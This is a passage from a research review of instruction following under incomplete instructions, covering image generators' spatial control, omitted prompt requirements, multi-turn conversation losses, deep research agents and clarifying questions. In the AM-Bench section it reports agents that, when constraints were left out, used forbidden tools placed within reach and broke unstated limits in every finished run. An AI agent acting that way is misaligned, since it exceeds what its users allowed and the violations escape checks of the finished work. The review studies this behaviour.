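*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft, to study whether models obey. It treats a conversation with a model as a system that the user steers with prompts. The reachable set is every outcome that an allowed sequence of prompts can produce from a given starting point. The controllable set is the outcomes that a user can reach from every starting point, or in practice from a large share of them.

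Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues draw prompts at random and record the outcomes. They prove how many draws are enough. Suppose there are N possible outcomes and the researcher wants to find every one that occurs with a probability of at least p. The chance of missing any of them is at most δ if the number of draws, m, satisfies

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

For example, a researcher testing which numbers of objects from 0 to 20 a model can draw has 21 possible outcomes to check. With p and δ both at 5%, 118 pictures are enough. If none of those pictures contains 17 objects, the researcher can be 95% confident that the model draws 17 in fewer than one in 20 attempts with such prompts. The researcher doesn't need to know how the model works, but the guarantee applies only to the kind of prompt sampled, so a better prompt might still produce 17 objects.

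A model can reach every outcome without following requests. For example, a model that drew five objects when asked for six, and six when asked for five, could reach both numbers but would never obey. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure calibration, or how closely the output follows the request. Reachability is related to producibility, and calibration to steerability.

They tested several image generators with very simple prompts, always starting from an empty conversation:

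- For object counts, they asked for 0 to 20 of each of 80 kinds of object on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, drew more objects when asked for more, with a median correlation above 0.9. But its median error was still about 3.5 objects.
- For location, they asked for one object in the centre or in one of the four corners. The models tended to put it in the centre whatever the prompt specified. FLUX-s reached all five places but often chose the wrong one.
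- For colour saturation, they asked for a percentage from 0 to 100. FLUX-s and SDXL covered the whole range, but their results had almost nothing to do with the number requested, with correlations below 0.1.

An object detector counted and located the objects, so some of the errors may be the detector's. The results also apply only to the models tested, which are less capable than the image generators of late 2026. The saturation test still shows the risk of judging a model by its range, since a user who sees both pale and vivid pictures might assume that the percentage controls the difference.

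### Whether captions are the cause

One proposed cause is that training captions seldom state spatial relations. Someone captioning a photograph of a bedroom might mention the bed and the desk, but has little reason to write that the desk is to the right of the bed. The training data therefore contains many images of desks to the right of beds, but few captions that describe that arrangement.

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained image generators from scratch on pictures of two objects, each paired with text stating the objects' spatial relation. The models learned the task almost perfectly, which suggests that their basic design can handle spatial relations if the training text states them, at least in very simple pictures.

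The SpatialGenEval team fine-tuned three existing generators on 15,400 pictures with detailed spatial descriptions, and their overall scores rose by 4.2 to 5.7 points. SDXL's score for position rose from 32.0% to 38.6%, and OmniGen2's from 55.9% to 62.1%. But the pictures came from 14 of the better open models, so better pictures, as well as better descriptions, may have raised the scores. Fine-tuning the same generators on the same pictures with vaguer captions would separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues' caption experiment kept the pictures the same, so it gives cleaner evidence that the information in captions matters, but it measured training error, not whether the models obeyed instructions.

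Training can also reward correct positions directly. *SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that breaks a prompt into requirements, locates the objects in the picture and checks each requirement. For counts, the reward is e^(−d), where d is the difference between the numbers requested and drawn, so an exact count earns 1 and a count off by one earns 0.37. After reinforcement learning with this system, Stable Diffusion and FLUX models followed spatial instructions more consistently, which shows that their ordinary training had not taught them everything they could learn.

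### Text encoders and planning

Another proposed cause is that the text encoder loses the order of the words. "The desk is left of the bed" and "the bed is left of the desk" contain the same words. If an encoder turned both into nearly the same vectors, the rest of the generator could not distinguish the two arrangements. Researchers have suspected that CLIP's text encoder, which many older generators used, has this problem. CLIP learned to match captions with pictures, which it can often do from the nouns alone.

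The SpatialGenEval scores fit this explanation. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses CLIP's encoder, scored 28.5%. Newer models that use T5, an encoder trained on text, mostly scored above 50%, and Qwen-Image, which uses a large language model, scored 60.6%. But the newer models also tend to be larger and have different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the encoder's effect. PixArt-alpha and PixArt-sigma both use T5 and are the same size, yet they scored 38.2% and 51.0%.

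Wang, Fan and Pan deliberately varied the encoder, training some of their models with T5 and others with random vectors in place of a trained encoder's output. Both kinds learned the task, but in different ways. With random vectors, one part of the network read the relation from the prompt and another part read the objects. With T5, the network read both from a single token (a word or part of a word), because the encoder had already combined them. A pretrained encoder therefore wasn't necessary for this simple task. The experiment doesn't show how much a better encoder would help with a crowded room, and the results with random vectors don't show how well CLIP would work.

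A language model can also plan the picture before the generator starts. In GenOlympiad, Hu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, without changing the generator or the judge. The overall strict score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On tasks that require a calculation, such as drawing dice that add up to a given total, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. On spatial and 3D tasks, the strict score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, and the partial-credit score hardly changed. Rewriting evidently helps when a language model can work out the missing step and put it into words, but it did not help the generator carry out spatial instructions.

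None of these experiments tested what causes the drift towards typical sizes. If the framing of training photographs is responsible, captions that state real dimensions might not be enough to correct the drift, because the same mug can fill the frame in one photograph and take up only a corner of another. The generator would also need to learn how far away the camera was.

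## Experiments that remove details from instructions to language models and agents

An image generator may put a desk in the wrong place because of spatial language. Travel advice, program code and database queries have no spatial layout, so when a model fails at those after an incomplete request, there must be another reason.

Researchers test this by removing or delaying details of a complete instruction and measuring how much performance drops. Xu and Wu used a similar method with robots. In the bedroom example, researchers would delete the desk's position from the prompt and still check where the desk ended up.

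### Requirements that developers leave out

A user who dislikes an answer can ask again, but a developer's prompt has to work for thousands of users. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied developers' prompts for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each task, such as warning travellers about the weather. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20, varied so that every requirement was left out equally often. Scripts and a language model checked the outputs against all 20.

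Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did so for 70.7% of format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional requirements, such as including a weather warning, which only some trips need. The models' defaults therefore cover what nearly everyone wants but often miss requirements that matter only in particular situations.

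The defaults were also unstable. The rate at which a model met an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as the rate for a stated one. Model updates could also change this rate. Between two versions of GPT-4o released about three months apart, the model became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. A developer who had tested the older version would have had no reason to ask for skimmable text. Across all the updates Yang and colleagues examined, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

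Stating every requirement creates a different problem, because models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each was stated alone. When a prompt contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and the smaller Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. If the failures were independent, GPT-4o would satisfy all 19 in about one response out of 20. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but the models also followed others less often without any obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to follow an instruction to use analogies and examples.

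Yang and colleagues had a search program choose which requirements to state. Its prompts were 41% to 45% shorter and raised Llama's average score by 3.8%. Developers seem to choose less well, since the models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when those requirements were left out.

All these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones probably handle long lists better. But following instructions more reliably would not stabilise the defaults, because a model cannot follow a requirement that nobody has stated.

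### The same information over several messages

Users often supply missing details later in the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use details supplied this way. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including coding, arithmetic and summarising documents, and split each into pieces.

In one instruction, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the rate, the target and the melting in later messages, at most one piece at a time. A language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The tested model was not told that more information was coming.

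The correct answer is five hours, because Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour after melting. A model that responds before it is told about the melting will answer three hours and then have to correct itself.

The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when instructions were split across several messages than when they were given complete. When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss. Scores fell even though the scoring favoured the split version, in which a model could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

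Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. They define aptitude as the 90th-percentile score across the runs, and unreliability as the difference between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, so the models could often still do the task, but users could rely on them much less. For example, a model with 10th- and 90th-percentile scores of 75 and 95 would fall to about 37 and 80.

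In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers.

Repeating the information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 with split instructions and 76.6 when a final message restated every piece. It scored 90.9 when it received the same list without the earlier conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation must account for the remaining 14-point gap. Brooker's argument that people arrive at a specification through repeated attempts therefore assumes a model that can abandon a wrong guess.

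### Repetitions on newer models

The experiment's code is public on Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page, and several groups have tested newer models, including Laban's own team, which tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

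*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for the small model Qwen3-14B. The original experiment also tested GPT-4o, so its result here suggests real but modest progress since then.

They also replayed the conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering only about a seventh of the average loss. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change fixed 51% of the failed conversations but made 15% of the successful ones fail. Deleting all the earlier replies evidently removes useful work as well as mistakes.

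More selective cleaning of the conversation history may work better. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), GPT-5-mini solved 92% of 100 coding tasks when it restarted from a cleaned-up history and 83% when it kept the full conversation. The problem persisted when models had documents to consult. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), even the best model tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 5.4 points on a measure of answer quality. Training may remove much of the loss, because *Found in Conversation* (2026) largely closed the gap in several models by training them on their own answers to complete instructions.

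### Research questions with a detail missing

Deep research agents search the web, read what they find and write a long report with citations. A user may wait a long time before discovering that the report answers a different question.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers to find out what people leave out. In 176 cases, the final query contained information that the initial one lacked. Of the initial queries, 45% lacked scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer (such as criteria for a comparison). Some lacked more than one of these.

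Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three existing benchmarks. A language model graded each report by how well it covered what the complete question asked for. These are the average scores out of 100 on one benchmark, ResearchQA:

| Question | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with tools | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.1 | 61.0 | 84.0 |
| Preferences removed | 69.4 | 49.6 | 76.3 |
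| Scope removed | 61.5 | 46.6 | 68.1 |
| Technical terms made vague | 56.5 | 44.9 | 62.4 |
| All three | 29.4 | 21.5 | 33.4 |

Scope and terminology mattered most. The figures for preferences are uncertain because only 27 of the 500 questions stated any. On the other two benchmarks, removing a single detail usually lowered scores less, and sometimes the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

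One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of tonsil surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42. But across the two benchmarks where Wen and colleagues could check citations, the cited documents supported the agents' claims about as often after details were removed as before. A user can therefore get a well-sourced report on the wrong subject and not notice the problem from its references.

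Wen and colleagues report that higher-scoring agents generally lose more points when details are removed, and suggest that agents trained specifically for deep research depend more on complete questions. With all three kinds of detail removed, Tongyi DeepResearch lost 51 points on ResearchQA and GPT-5.4 lost 40. But Tongyi DeepResearch lost a smaller share of its starting score (60%, compared with 65% for GPT-5.4), so its larger point loss mostly reflects its higher starting score. On another benchmark, ScholarQA-Bench, GPT-5.4 had the highest score with complete questions and lost the least.

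The agents rarely reacted to the missing information. On ResearchQA questions with all the details removed, GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 18.1% of runs, stated an assumption in 7.6% and did neither in 74.3%. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch asked in about 1% of runs or fewer. When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in 1.7% of runs. Nobody answered the agents' requests for clarification, so part of GPT-5.4's drop in performance may come from runs where it asked a question and never wrote a report.

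In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more than reports by agents that noticed no gap. Agents may notice a gap mainly when the question has become hard to interpret, which is also when they are most likely to guess wrong, so this result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm.

### Agents that act on incomplete instructions

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that change files or run programs instead of writing reports. They removed information from 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions for a folder. They combined five language models with four harnesses, programs that give a model its tools and manage its work.

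| What was missing | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without the constraints in their instructions, the agents finished as often as before, but every finished run broke an unstated limit. Checking only the finished work would not have revealed these violations. Huang and colleagues had deliberately put forbidden tools within reach, and an agent that doesn't know about a ban has no reason to avoid them. This is a more ordinary cause than the one in the proxy theorem, which predicts that an optimiser will sacrifice whatever its objective omits. The deliberate placement of the tools also makes the 0% weak evidence of how often agents break unstated limits in ordinary work.

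The estimates in *AM-Bench* imply that agents asked for clarification in roughly 30% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only about 5% when the constraints were missing. An agent without a goal can tell that it doesn't know what to produce, but nothing in the task shows it that a prohibition is missing.

Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates on complete instructions but the two lowest average success rates on incomplete ones.

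Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, used omissions that real clients had made. They built 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. Two coding agents attempted every task under three conditions, and a task counted as passed only if the software passed all its tests:

| What the agent knew | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
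| The client's initial request | 6% | 5% |
| The initial request, plus answers to its own questions | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna failed a quarter of the tasks even with complete requirements, mostly because of the model's own limitations. Missing information lowered its pass rate by another 69 percentage points, and asking questions recovered 43 of them. GPT-6 Astra had the best result of the nine models tested, passing 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

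The 6% figure probably understates how well the agents can guess a client's wishes, because the tests also depended on conventions such as how to start the program and what form its output should take. These conventions are arbitrary, so an agent could not infer them even from a thorough understanding of the client's business, just as no model can guess the random string in Pass's example.

The kind of detail that matters most depends on the task. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 incomplete software tasks and found that information about errors had the strongest association with success, ahead of general statements of the goal. An error message often makes the goal of a repair clear, whereas an agent in *AM-Bench* that received no goal had little other information to work from.

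### What professionals write for an AI and for a colleague

People leave out less detail when they expect the reader to need more of it. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 professionals with extensive experience of AI to choose a project that would take a few months. Each spent 20 minutes describing it for an AI and 20 minutes describing it for a human colleague. The descriptions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 words for the colleague.

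All 16 gave the AI detailed instructions about what to produce, and eight told it which sources to use. Many also wrote rules for when it should stop and report. One asked for a daily summary of what the AI had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next. When writing to colleagues, they tended to explain why the project mattered, raise open questions and invite suggestions, and they left much of the method to the colleague.

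A participant planning a home renovation listed sources for the AI, including the city's planning department and social media posts. He would have given a human only the paragraphs about his motivation, because he wouldn't hire anyone who didn't know to consult the planning department. Another participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated one that was hard to maintain. He expected a colleague to work out that the project needed something simpler.

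In Wagner et al.'s terms, the participants relied on pragmatic underspecification with colleagues but did not trust an AI to handle it. Some omissions in ordinary prompts may therefore be habits from human conversation, which users can drop when they have the time and a reason. But twenty minutes is much longer than most people spend on a prompt.

The extra detail may not have helped. Nobody carried out the projects to check, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that some of the added instructions would have repeated what a model does anyway or distracted it from other instructions. The participants all worked at one institution and were thinking of the models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude 3.7. Writers also cannot specify what they have not yet decided. One participant said that people often "don't necessarily have a clear picture" of what they want at the start.

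### Omissions that the experimenter chooses

Deletion experiments start with a complete instruction. Real users have no such text, and they often leave out details they have not thought of.

Yang and colleagues gave every requirement the same chance of being missing, but developers do not omit requirements at random, and the size of the loss depends on which ones they omit. The models' defaults will usually make up for missing formatting requirements but will usually fail on special cases that developers have not thought of. The average loss of 22.6% therefore describes neither developers who mostly omit formatting requirements nor those who mostly omit special cases, and the experiment cannot show which group is more common.

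Wen and colleagues came closer to real omissions by taking their categories from researchers' own queries. They also applied their rewriting method to the researchers' final queries and asked GPT-4o to distinguish the rewritten queries from the researchers' actual initial ones. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one test and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. The artificial queries therefore look realistic, but the test compares only their wording. A researcher who adds "in children" after reading a report may have forgotten to say it at first, or may have learned from the report that age matters. Asking a question beforehand could help in the first case but might get no useful answer in the second.

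Experiments with simulated users don't show this difference because these users always have the answer. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user had all the information from the start, and none of it changed. Laban suspects that people who change their minds during a conversation would cause larger losses.

*SWE-Clar* has the same weakness, although its initial requests come from real jobs. A language model plays the client and has the complete requirements before the agent asks anything. In the original conversations, an average of 31% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up only after the first quarter of the exchange. Some clients may have known these requirements from the start without stating them, but others may have worked them out during the project, in which case an agent that asked all its questions on the first day would not have learned them.

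## Experiments that add drawings, layouts, choices or questions to text

Software agents that could question a client passed far more tasks than agents that had only the client's first request. Someone who wants a picture can also answer questions, draw a box, drag furniture around a model room or pick one of several options.

If a model puts a desk on the wrong wall when given only a text prompt, but on the right wall when the user draws a box there, the problem was conveying the position through text. Either the prompt left out the position, or it stated the position and the model didn't use it. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they also vary the wording.

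### How an image generator takes in a layout

ControlNet, introduced in 2023, takes a picture as well as a text prompt. The picture can be an outline drawing, a stick figure in the desired pose or a depth map, in which brightness shows how far away each surface is. Its developers froze an existing image generator, copied part of its network and trained the copy to use these pictures. The copy passes its results to the original through connections whose weights start at zero, so the generator works as before when training begins.

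Other methods accept labelled boxes. *MetaPoint* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by how the box reaches the network. GLIGEN (2023) adds layers to the generator to process the boxes. ReCo adds 1,000 words for positions to the text encoder's vocabulary. EliGen restricts attention, the mechanism by which each part of the picture draws on the words, so that a phrase such as "white car" mainly affects the region the user marked for it.

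MetaPoint itself writes coordinates into the prompt. Many current models handle words and patches of the picture in one sequence, and label each patch with a code for its row and column. MetaPoint adds one new token that means "a point" and attaches the code of the desired place to it:

X(u, v) = X_mp + [PE_u, PE_v]

X_mp is the learned vector for the token, and PE_u and PE_v are the codes for row u and column v. The codes consist of sines and cosines, which can also be computed for fractional values of u and v, so a point can lie between two patches. Two tokens mark opposite corners of a box, so ten would give the positions and sizes of all five pieces of furniture in the bedroom, provided they stand parallel to the walls.

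Zhou and colleagues trained the open model BAGEL to use these tokens and tested it on COCO-MIG, a benchmark that specifies a box for each object. The model drew 84.7% of the objects correctly, compared with 66.4% for the best earlier method and 29.6% for GLIGEN. GPT-4o and Google's Nano Banana both missed the intended location when given an editing instruction with coordinates written as ordinary numbers.

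COCO-MIG supplies the boxes, so it measures how well a model follows a layout. It does not show whether people can provide a layout themselves, or whether they would do worse with words.

### Adding regions to a prompt

*When Do Spatial Plans Help Text-to-Image Generation?* (Han and Zhang, 2026) compared regions with words on the same model. The model was Qwen-Image with an EliGen adapter, a small set of additional weights that lets it accept regions. Each of the 192 test cases was a request for two objects in a given order, such as a white toy car above a yellow one. A picture passed if it showed the right objects in the right order, separated by at least 5% of the picture's width or height.

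| Input | Right objects in the right order | Also no overlap | Also a gap of at least 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, original model | 187 | 181 | 152 |
| Text, model with adapter | 186 | 184 | 166 |
| Text and regions chosen by a language model | 172 | 172 | 169 |
| Text and fixed regions | 190 | 190 | 190 |

The fixed regions were two squares, each 30% of the picture's width, with 20% of the picture between them. They raised the number of passes from 166 to 190. In 20 of the 24 additional passes, the objects were already in the right order without the regions, and the regions separated them. The model had little trouble with "above", a categorical relation, so the regions mostly helped it meet the metric requirement.

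The comparison needs a version with the adapter but no regions, because the adapter's weights alone raised the passes in the table from 152 to 166, even though the model received only text. A researcher who compared only the original model with the full system would have credited the regions with 38 additional passes instead of 24.

The prompts for these 192 cases probably asked for the missing gaps, although the paper does not print them. Han and Zhang write that the failed pictures "missed the specified spacing", and the pass rate without regions was 86%. That is close to the 81% the same model reached in their next experiment when the prompt stated the gap, and well above the 44% it reached when the prompt didn't. If the prompts did state the gap, the words were sufficient and the model failed to follow them in about one case in seven.

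Regions chosen by a language model worked barely better than text alone. In 20 of the 23 failures with these regions, an object was missing, malformed or otherwise wrong. A correct layout can therefore still make it harder for the generator to draw the objects.

Additional input can make results worse. In a small test on 32 of the cases, Han and Zhang gave each object its own phrase but let both phrases apply to the whole picture. Only six pictures passed, compared with 27 with text alone.

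### When a sentence and a region disagree

Han and Zhang then varied the wording and the regions together in 288 new cases. One version of each prompt gave only the objects, their order and the setting. The other added a request for a gap of at least 5%. Han and Zhang also tried a second pair of regions, moved inward until only 1.25% of the picture lay between them.

| Input besides the prompt | Passes without the sentence | Passes with the sentence | Change in percentage points |
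|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126 | 233 | +37.2 |
| Regions far apart | 276 | 277 or 278 | +0.3 to +0.7 |
| Regions close together | 46 | 66 | +6.9 |

With text alone, adding one sentence nearly doubled the number of outputs that passed, so ordinary words can convey a metric demand to a current model. But this demand was easy. By Pass's measure, which compares how likely the output is with and without an instruction, the sentence supplied about 0.9 bits. Placing a piece of furniture to the nearest five centimetres along one wall takes 6.6 bits.

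The sentence could add little when the regions were far apart, because 276 of those pictures already passed. The close regions left plenty of room for improvement, since 230 pictures made without the sentence had the right objects in the right order and failed only on the gap. The sentence turned 30 failures into passes but ten passes into failures, a net gain that could be chance by the study's own criterion. The sentence widened the average gap by 6.4% of the picture with text alone and by 1.8% with the close regions.

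The model mostly followed the regions, although a mask does not fix an object's edges and the model could have drawn two smaller cars and left the gap. In an earlier test, Han and Zhang swapped the two objects' regions without changing the descriptions. The objects swapped places too, contrary to the order the user had asked for.

This is awkward for someone who draws a rough sketch and uses words for the details. A person who places two boxes almost side by side may have meant only "this one on the left", but the model treats their closeness as part of the request, and a later sentence does little to correct it. When the model was given both the close regions and the sentence, 23% of the pictures passed, compared with 81% for the sentence alone. Wagner and colleagues recommend mixing natural and formal language, but this works only if the system follows the user's more exact statement, whatever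 form it takes.

The experiment tested one generator and one adapter on pairs of objects. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the pictures, and a person checked only 59 of the 1,728. When another model redrew the boxes on 90 randomly chosen pictures, two results changed. Both models may have made the same errors, but those errors would have to be large to explain the 30-point difference between the text-only pictures and those with close regions.

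### Layouts that a system derives from the text

Some systems produce the layout themselves. *SpatialGuard* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns a prompt into a 3D plan with a camera and a position, size and direction for every object. The system renders the plan, generates a picture from it and checks the picture against the relations in the prompt. If the picture gets one wrong, the system moves or resizes an object in the plan and tries again.

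This can help when the generator would have missed information in the prompt. But if the prompt doesn't mention a desk, its placement is still a guess, as it is with a prompt rewriter.

Han and Zhang tested whether such a plan is worth the computation it takes, using an artificial setting where they could measure everything. The pictures had 32 by 32 pixels and two or three coloured shapes, and the text gave exact positions, as in "a blue square at x 11 y 20 size 7". They trained 18 pairs of models. One model in each pair first predicted a layout from the text and then drew from both the layout and the text. The other learned to draw directly from the text. Both used the same total computation.

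Han and Zhang scored each picture by dividing the area the drawn and correct shapes shared by the total area they covered together. The direct models averaged 0.738 and the planning models 0.722, and working directly from text was no worse in a statistical test. When Han and Zhang corrected the positions and sizes in the plans, the planning models' average rose to 0.752.

Drawing from an accurate layout was therefore slightly better than drawing from text, but the planner's mistakes outweighed that advantage. A user who draws the layout avoids those mistakes because they place the boxes where they want them. The experiment is weaker evidence about large generators, whose training captions rarely state coordinates.

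### Dragging objects in three dimensions

Han and Zhang chose their regions by rule, but in *Canvas3D*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people specify a layout themselves. The user types what the scene should contain, and a language model assembles 3D objects into a first arrangement. The user then drags and turns the objects, moves the camera and adjusts the light. The system converts the scene into guides, such as a depth map, that an image generator uses to make the final picture.

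Twelve participants, five with a background in visual design, had up to 15 minutes to match the composition of a target image. Each did this with Canvas3D and with a baseline in which they moved plain boxes with sliders. Both systems used the same generator.

| Measure | Canvas3D | Sliders and boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Intended kinds of object present (%) | 86.6 | 42.8 |
| Spatial relations matching the target (score out of 100) | 74.4 | 35.8 |
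| Participants' rating of their own success (out of 7) | 5.00 | 2.83 |
| Effort (out of 7) | 2.42 | 4.67 |

The study did not compare the 3D canvas with a text prompt, so it does not show that the canvas works better than one. Both systems let users state an exact layout, but they differed in how users entered it and what the generator received. Participants forgot which slider controlled depth, and one found it harder to work from numbers. Some had so much trouble that they submitted pictures with objects missing. The generator also had difficulty distinguishing plain boxes, and once merged several objects in a yard into a house. Part of the difference between the systems therefore comes from the model, even though both used the same one.

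An exact channel can thus still serve users badly. Like the 25 numbers for the bedroom, the sliders require values that few people have in mind. Numbers are still useful for small corrections. One of the designers wanted to type them to move a cup slightly backward because dragging was too coarse.

When a participant put a car close to a house on the canvas, both had nearly the same brightness in the depth map, and the generator sometimes failed to draw the car.

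*SpatialPrompt* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets users draw in the air. Wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset, the user sketches an object's outline with a 3D pen and describes its material and style aloud, and a text-to-3D service completes the object. The real room stays visible, so the user can draw a chair next to a real table and get the relative scale right without measuring.

There is little evidence that the system works. Three members of a laboratory, all with at least two years' experience with such headsets, tried it in two ten-minute sessions, with no text-only condition for comparison. They found sketching and speaking intuitive but noticed occasional errors in details and proportions. Yu and colleagues say that studies with non-experts and professional designers are still needed.

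### Systems that ask questions

A user may also leave something out without noticing, and drawing tools don't point out the omission. Many generators fill such gaps without telling the user. *Lens* instructs its prompt rewriter to add reasonable visual details, avoid words such as "maybe" and not ask questions.

Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, built agents that show their guesses about the intended image as an editable graph of objects, properties and relations. For a prompt about a cartoon rabbit, the graph gives a 61% probability that the rabbit is white and 52% that it is big. The user can correct an entry or answer a question about it.

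In automated tests, a second agent was given a target image and answered the questions. The resulting images scored at least twice as high as ordinary generation on VQAScore, an automatic measure of how well an image fits a description. But ordinary generation had only the short first prompt, so the result mainly confirms that more information helps. In a separate study, at least 90% of participants found the agents and their graphs helpful.

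An agent that can ask anything has to decide what is worth asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* defines the value of a question as the result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the result it can expect now:

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the answer, y is the output and U(y) is its value to the user. Suppose the user would rate the bedroom 10 with the desk on the intended wall and 4 otherwise, and the assistant's best guess is right 40% of the time. The expected rating is 6.4 without asking and 10 after asking, so the question is worth 3.6 points. If wrongly guessing between oak and pine for the wardrobe would lower the rating by only half a point, asking about the wood is worth at most a quarter of a point.

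The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask useful questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewarded the model for the details it recovered from a simulated user. When it could ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 78% of the missing details, compared with 28% before training. When it could not ask questions, it recovered about 14%, no more than before training, so the training had improved its questions but not its guesses.

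They then had 76 people use both versions to match a photograph. Participants wrote a prompt, answered as many questions as they liked and received one picture at the end.

| Average per picture | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the exchange | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity over the first prompt | 0.009 | 0.016 |

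Participants could look at the photograph the whole time, and half of their first prompts had 74 words or more. The prompts still left out enough for good questions to improve the result. Both groups answered questions, so the experiment shows that good questions work better than poor ones, but not whether answering good questions is a better use of seven minutes than revising the prompt.

### Asking compared with writing

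Two other experiments made that comparison. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave 388 people five minutes each to describe their preferences on one of three topics: which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. Some wrote a paragraph, while others answered questions from GPT-4, which then predicted their decisions on new cases.

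Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in all three domains, although the difference in the moral domain could be due to chance. Open questions and invented examples did not always beat the paragraphs. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information at all. This may be noise, but some participants had described a rule they did not hold. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted "user@domain.edu". The instruction was clear and GPT-4 could follow it, but the participant was mistaken about their own preferences, so more exact wording would not have corrected the error.

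In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, half of the participants wrote prompts for a design of their own, and half answered questions by choosing among illustrated options, such as a mountain or a boot for a hiking club's icon. Both groups had 15 minutes. The questionnaire covered the three gaps that Subramonyam and colleagues describe, as well as overall support. The group that answered questions gave a total rating of 21.8 out of 28, compared with 18.2 for the group that wrote prompts. The two groups reported about the same workload.

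They also needed fewer pictures to reach one they were happy with, 4.9 instead of 8.1 on average. But each answered about ten or eleven questions and found only 53% of them useful. If a question takes ten seconds to answer, the questions save time overall only when a picture takes longer than about half a minute to generate. With a system as slow as Marble, three fewer attempts would save at least 24 minutes.

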